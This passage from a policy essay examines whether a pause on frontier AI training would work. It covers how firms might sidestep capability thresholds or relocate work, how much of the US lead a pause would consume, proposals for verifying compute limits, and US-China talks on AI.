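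Both estimates assume that one laboratory's work could replace another's, and they leave out the people who carried on abroad. Missing a single idea could have caused a longer delay. But McCarthy thought that some of the advances AI needed were conceptual, and that no amount of money could produce them on schedule. Neural networks also needed much faster computers, which the SRC could not have supplied. A delay of a few months therefore seems more plausible than one of a decade.

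### Renaming frontier AI

A company that wanted to avoid a halt today could dispute which work the halt covered, so it would have less need to invent a new subject. The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories not to train systems "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o the following May. It kept the number 4 in both names, and whether either model was more powerful than GPT-4 depends on the test.

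Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to "significantly more capable" models. If a regulator defined this as scoring at least 20 per cent better than the previous model, a company could build three models in a row, each 15 per cent better than the last, and end up 52 per cent ahead without waiting. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that served a waiting period. The second model would then be 32 per cent better and would have to wait. Companies would still argue over which tests to use.

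Limits based on computing power are harder to dispute, but they go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model with an eighth of the computing power in two years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the rules.

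A halt on one narrow kind of research may not stop the capability from improving through more general work. The companies that reportedly paused their cryptography research could still train models to be better at mathematics in general, and those models might become better at breaking codes without anyone calling the work cryptography.

### Moving to another company or country

AI researchers change employers easily, and California, where many of them live, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 over disagreements about OpenAI's direction. If one company halted its work, its most impatient researchers could move to a company that had not.

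Moving to another country is harder for a company that needs a huge data centre, but not impossible. OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 that they would build a very large one in Abu Dhabi. But exporting the most advanced American chips there requires a licence, which the US government could make conditional on obeying a pause.

Work on open-weight models could continue during a pause without moving, because copies already exist in many places. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. A government that forbids new releases can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. But users can't easily turn such a model into a frontier model, because that would take far more computing power than most of them have, so a pause could still limit how capable the circulating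 models become.

### How much of a lead a pause uses up

A lead here means the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and its nearest rival reaching it. If the lead is six months and only the leader stops for 90 days, it loses about half its lead.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models from all countries. The two averages differ partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in the earlier years. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind, so both figures are reasonable to try, but they don't measure the current gap.

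The table shows how many months of lead remain after a three-month halt. In the middle column, the halt delays the rival half as much as it delays the leader.

| Lead before the halt | Rival carries on | Rival loses 1.5 months | Rival loses 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (open-weight average) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 (smallest Chinese gap) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 (the example) | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 7 (Chinese average) | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
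| 14 (largest Chinese gap) | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |

A rival might lose time because it has agreed to wait, or because it learns from the leader's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. A company that depended entirely on such copying could match the leader's last release but not pass it, so if the leader's next advance came three months late, the copier's would too. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on copying, but they also do original research, so the middle column is probably more accurate than the last one.

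The table assumes a complete halt, but Amodei's wait is milder. Lifland estimates it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. If a rival carried on, that would use up a little under a third of a seven-month lead. The lead may also be longer than comparisons of public models suggest, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. If that rival is a month behind and does not stop, a 90-day halt leaves the former leader two months behind. This makes Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait for itself easier to understand. A law that covered every American company would remove the problem of domestic rivals and leave only the foreign rivals in the table.

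### Reasons to expect less displacement

Continuing Michie's kind of research in 1974 took a computer, a camera and a few colleagues. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A researcher who leaves a halted project can take the ideas, but would need another such data centre to continue the work. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the ones American AI companies use.

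There are also few places such work could go. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch had identified, the United States had about three-quarters and China about 15 per cent. The list covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners may hide more than American ones. Still, if the United States and China both paused, no third country could quickly take over the work at the same scale. If only the United States paused, Chinese companies could continue, but they would have fewer and weaker chips and, once they caught up, nobody ahead of them to copy. They would therefore probably take longer to pass the American frontier than to reach it.

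The history of British AI in the 1970s and early 1980s suggests that expertise is also slow to rebuild. But a pause of a few months would not disperse a research team as a decade of scarce funding did. The companies would keep their staff and chips, and could use the time to plan what to train next. A short pause would therefore be less damaging, but the companies would also recover some of the lost progress quickly once training restarted.

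### Verifying a shared pause

Each government would want to know that the other had stopped. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The chips in a data centre would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

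In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, through measures such as protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

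The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants a long halt, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. If each averaged 40 per cent of that, sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit. A violator with 1,600 hidden chips would need less than three weeks, so inspectors would have to find clusters of that size quickly.

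A shared halt to large training runs would be easier to verify than Amodei's milder rule, a waiting period that would restrict the use of models to write code for a company's own researchers. Companies would want to keep serving customers during a pause, and they use the same kinds of chips for this as for training. An inspector could probably tell a long pretraining run from ordinary use, but it would be much harder to tell whether a model was writing code for a customer or for the company's own researchers.

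Verification does not have to be perfect if the leading country has time to react. A country with a seven-month lead that discovered cheating after two months would still be about five months ahead. With a three-month lead, it would be only about one month ahead, and its officials might refuse to take the risk.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections or restrict AI development.

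After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

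Neither government has publicly proposed a shared pause. The incident channel could still help prepare for one, because each side would learn how quickly the other reports bad news and how much detail it will share. Inspections would be much harder for both governments to accept, since they would have to let a rival's experts into the data centres they most want to protect.
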